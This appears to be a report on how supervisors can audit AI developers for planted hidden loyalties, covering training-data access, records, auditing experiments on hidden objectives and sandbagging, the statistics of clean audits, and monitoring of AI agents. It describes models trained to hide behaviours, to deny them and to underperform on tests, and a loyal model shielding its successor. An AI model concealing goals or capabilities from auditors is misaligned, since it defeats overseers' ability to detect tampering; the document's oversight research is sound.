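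The code is especially useful for post-training, where outsiders currently see least. It shows what the graders reward, which examples the filters discard and in what order the training happens. A supervisor can compare this with the published model specification. If the specification requires balance on political subjects but a grader gives higher scores to answers that favour one party, the supervisor can find the conflict in the code without having to observe the model giving biased answers.

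The supervisor has to know that she has received all the training data and that the developer trained the model on it. Someone who had planted a loyalty in the model could leave the relevant files out of her copy. With a tamper-proof log of the kind Banerjee and Aarne recommend, she could compare her copy with what the log recorded during training. There is also too much data for people to read, so software has to choose what they look at.

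### Records and interviews

A supervisor who wants to know why a model turned out as it did has to read the developers' records and interview the people involved. Records can show who proposed a dataset, who approved it, what the company's own tests found and what managers did about the results. Such records are often the only way to tell abuse from negligence or honest error. For example, no test of a model would have revealed the warning that two OpenAI employees emailed to executives before the Hugging Face attack.

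Interviews can cover what nobody wrote down, such as a manager's spoken instruction. But staff are more reliable about what happened than about what they have to estimate. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to staff, training information and results for unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia artificial* reports METR's conclusion that progress was nearly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls inside the company, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

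These figures measure different things, because a researcher may finish a task much sooner without the whole company advancing at the same rate. They still show why a supervisor should be careful with staff surveys. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* cites the evaluators' own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

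METR's study also shows that a supervisor can learn a good deal without being able to prove it to anyone else. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions, saying it could help other AI developers. METR warned that the public would have to trust its judgment more than usual. That is tolerable for an estimate of how fast a company is progressing, but it would be much harder to accept if METR were reporting that it had found no hidden loyalty.

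### Experiments with deliberately hidden behaviour

Nobody knows which released models, if any, contain a hidden objective, so researchers can't test their methods on real cases. Instead, they train a model to have one and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues ran this exercise in 2025 with four teams that had varying access to the model, and three found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, tools that examine a model's internal activity could recover the hidden objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

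This was encouraging, but the exercise did not include models that had nothing hidden in them but were built to mislead the teams, so it couldn't show how often a team would wrongly report finding something hidden.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Britain's AI Security Institute that tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which means that a model conceals how capable it is, for instance by doing badly on a test on purpose. The investigators received five models, two of which were sandbagging. After a combined 160 hours of work, they classified only one model correctly, whereas labelling all five as sandbaggers would have got two right. They missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly labelled the three models that were not sandbagging.

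The investigators then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, which raised their score to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not reliably show which models were. Removing the sandbagging may be enough for a supervisor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is, but not for one who wants to know whether somebody tampered with it. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate how often such methods work.

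*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, gives rough rates for how often an investigator finds a hidden behaviour. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model many times and finished each investigation with ten guesses. *AuditBench* counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right, which is generous.

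The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary chat, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, in which another AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts. The investigator did well when a behaviour appeared in everyday answers, as flattery does. The better tools lost most of their benefit on the models that were hardest to audit.

Tools that examined the inside of the model did no better than the best query tools, and one of them made the investigator considerably worse. This weakens, but doesn't refute, Casper and colleagues' case for access to the weights, at least with today's tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, and a skilled person might have done better. The best query tool also bypassed the normal chat format, which ordinary users usually can't do. The case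 for showing supervisors the training data and records is unaffected, because the investigator had neither.

A supervisor with every kind of access would still have to combine the results. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive AI, describes auditing through training data, through queries and through a model's internals as complementary, but presents combining them as a largely unsolved problem.

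### How reassuring a clean audit should be

Suppose that 5 per cent of models have a hidden loyalty, a figure invented for illustration because nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that an audit detects 10 per cent of these models and never flags a model without a hidden loyalty. Out of 1,000 models, 50 would have a hidden loyalty, and the audit would find 5 of them. Of the 995 models that pass, 45 would still have one. A model that passes therefore has a 45 ÷ 995 chance of having a hidden loyalty, or about 4.5 per cent, which is only slightly below the 5 per cent chance before the audit.

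An audit that detects 90 per cent of cases finds 45 of the 50. Of the 955 models that pass, only 5 hide a loyalty, which is about 0.5 per cent. In general, if p is the chance of a hidden loyalty before the audit and d is the share of cases that the audit detects, the chance that remains after a clean result is:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

At AuditBench's success rates, the remaining chance would be about 3.3 per cent after ordinary chat and 2.2 per cent with the best tool. Both figures are probably too low for a frontier model, because someone who planted a real loyalty would have a strong reason to hide it well.

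Repeating a weak audit helps less than one might hope, because a loyalty that escapes one method will probably escape the same method again. Ten audits that each detected 10 per cent of cases would together find about 65 per cent of them if their results were independent, but ten audits using the same method would probably find fewer. A supervisor would do better to spend the money on a different kind of access.

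False alarms cause a different problem. If the better audit also flagged 10 per cent of the models without a hidden loyalty, it would flag 95 of them along with the 45 that had one. Only about a third of the flagged models would have a hidden loyalty. A regulator could reasonably open an investigation on that basis, but it would be unfair to withdraw a model or end somebody's career without checking the data and the records first.

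If an auditor certifies only that it found nothing, the certificate is therefore close to meaningless. The auditor should also publish how often its method finds hidden behaviour planted as a test. Such figures barely exist for frontier models. The think tank IFP, which believes that tampering during development can range from difficult to impossible to detect, has proposed a $250 million government pilot to produce better evidence. In the pilot, friendly attackers would test the defences of leading AI companies by tampering with training data and models, while other teams tried to find and prevent the damage. This is expensive, but without something like it, nobody can tell whether a clean audit of a frontier model is closer to the 10 per cent case or the 90 per cent case.

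### When AI systems do much of the programming

The records supervisors need are changing because AI systems now do much of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is based on lines of code, a poor measure of the code's importance.

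In September Anthropic also published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

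All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic calculated the research estimate from its internal records, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* questioned an earlier statement by Amodei about the share of code that AI wrote. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball compares the situation to a law that made companies publish accounts nobody audited. METR's study was a partial check. It attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, and found that staff still used the models mainly as assistants.

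Even if the exact figures are wrong, it is fairly clear that AI agents are doing more of the work, which reduces the share that any person sees. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that its AI agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

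Anthropic was still enlarging its technical teams, although beginners fell from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The company has not replaced its staff, but it has more employees now, and each knows less about what happened there.

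An engineer who trained a model by hand can remember an odd request and describe it to an inspector in an interview years later. If an agent did the work overnight, the employee who started it may not know which examples it added to the dataset or why. In that case, the best evidence may be the agent's log. The log should include the instruction, who gave it, the version of the model that carried it out and every change that followed. Neither the person who gave the instruction nor the agents should be able to edit it.

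If a person has to approve any change to the training data, the graders or the filters, and the approvals are logged, an inspector has at least one person to question. But the approver needs time to read the change. iXBT reports that in some teams at Anthropic, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. A developer would do better to require careful approval of the few kinds of change that shape how a model behaves than quick approval of everything.

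Naming who is responsible becomes more important for a similar reason. An executive who can blame a mistake on one of 30,000 agents has an even better excuse than the British bankers who blamed their committees. If the company has named her in advance as the person responsible for training data, she has a reason to find out what the agents are doing with it.

### Whether AI could make inspection cheaper

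The same technology could help supervisors. An agent's work leaves a written trail, unlike most conversations between engineers, so a developer that keeps its logs might be easier to inspect than one where people do everything. An AI system can also read a training set that would take a person several lifetimes to read. AuditBench's investigator ran on a small, relatively cheap model, and Sheshadri and colleagues could run it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

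Some evidence also comes from real work. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When it ran the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic also gave Claude agents a research problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic admits that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

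Inspection would have to become much more efficient to keep up, because AI also produces more to inspect. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the work needed to check a line of code fell by half over the same period, checking all of that code would still take four times as much work. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

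An AI reviewer that finds accidental bugs may still be bad at finding what someone has deliberately hidden. Relying on a model to inspect its own successor would be especially unwise, since a secretly loyal model might overlook the same loyalty in the next one. A supervisor should use models from more than one developer, test them regularly on planted examples, and have people check a sample of what the models pass as well as what they flag. Even then, the models can inspect only what the developer hands over.
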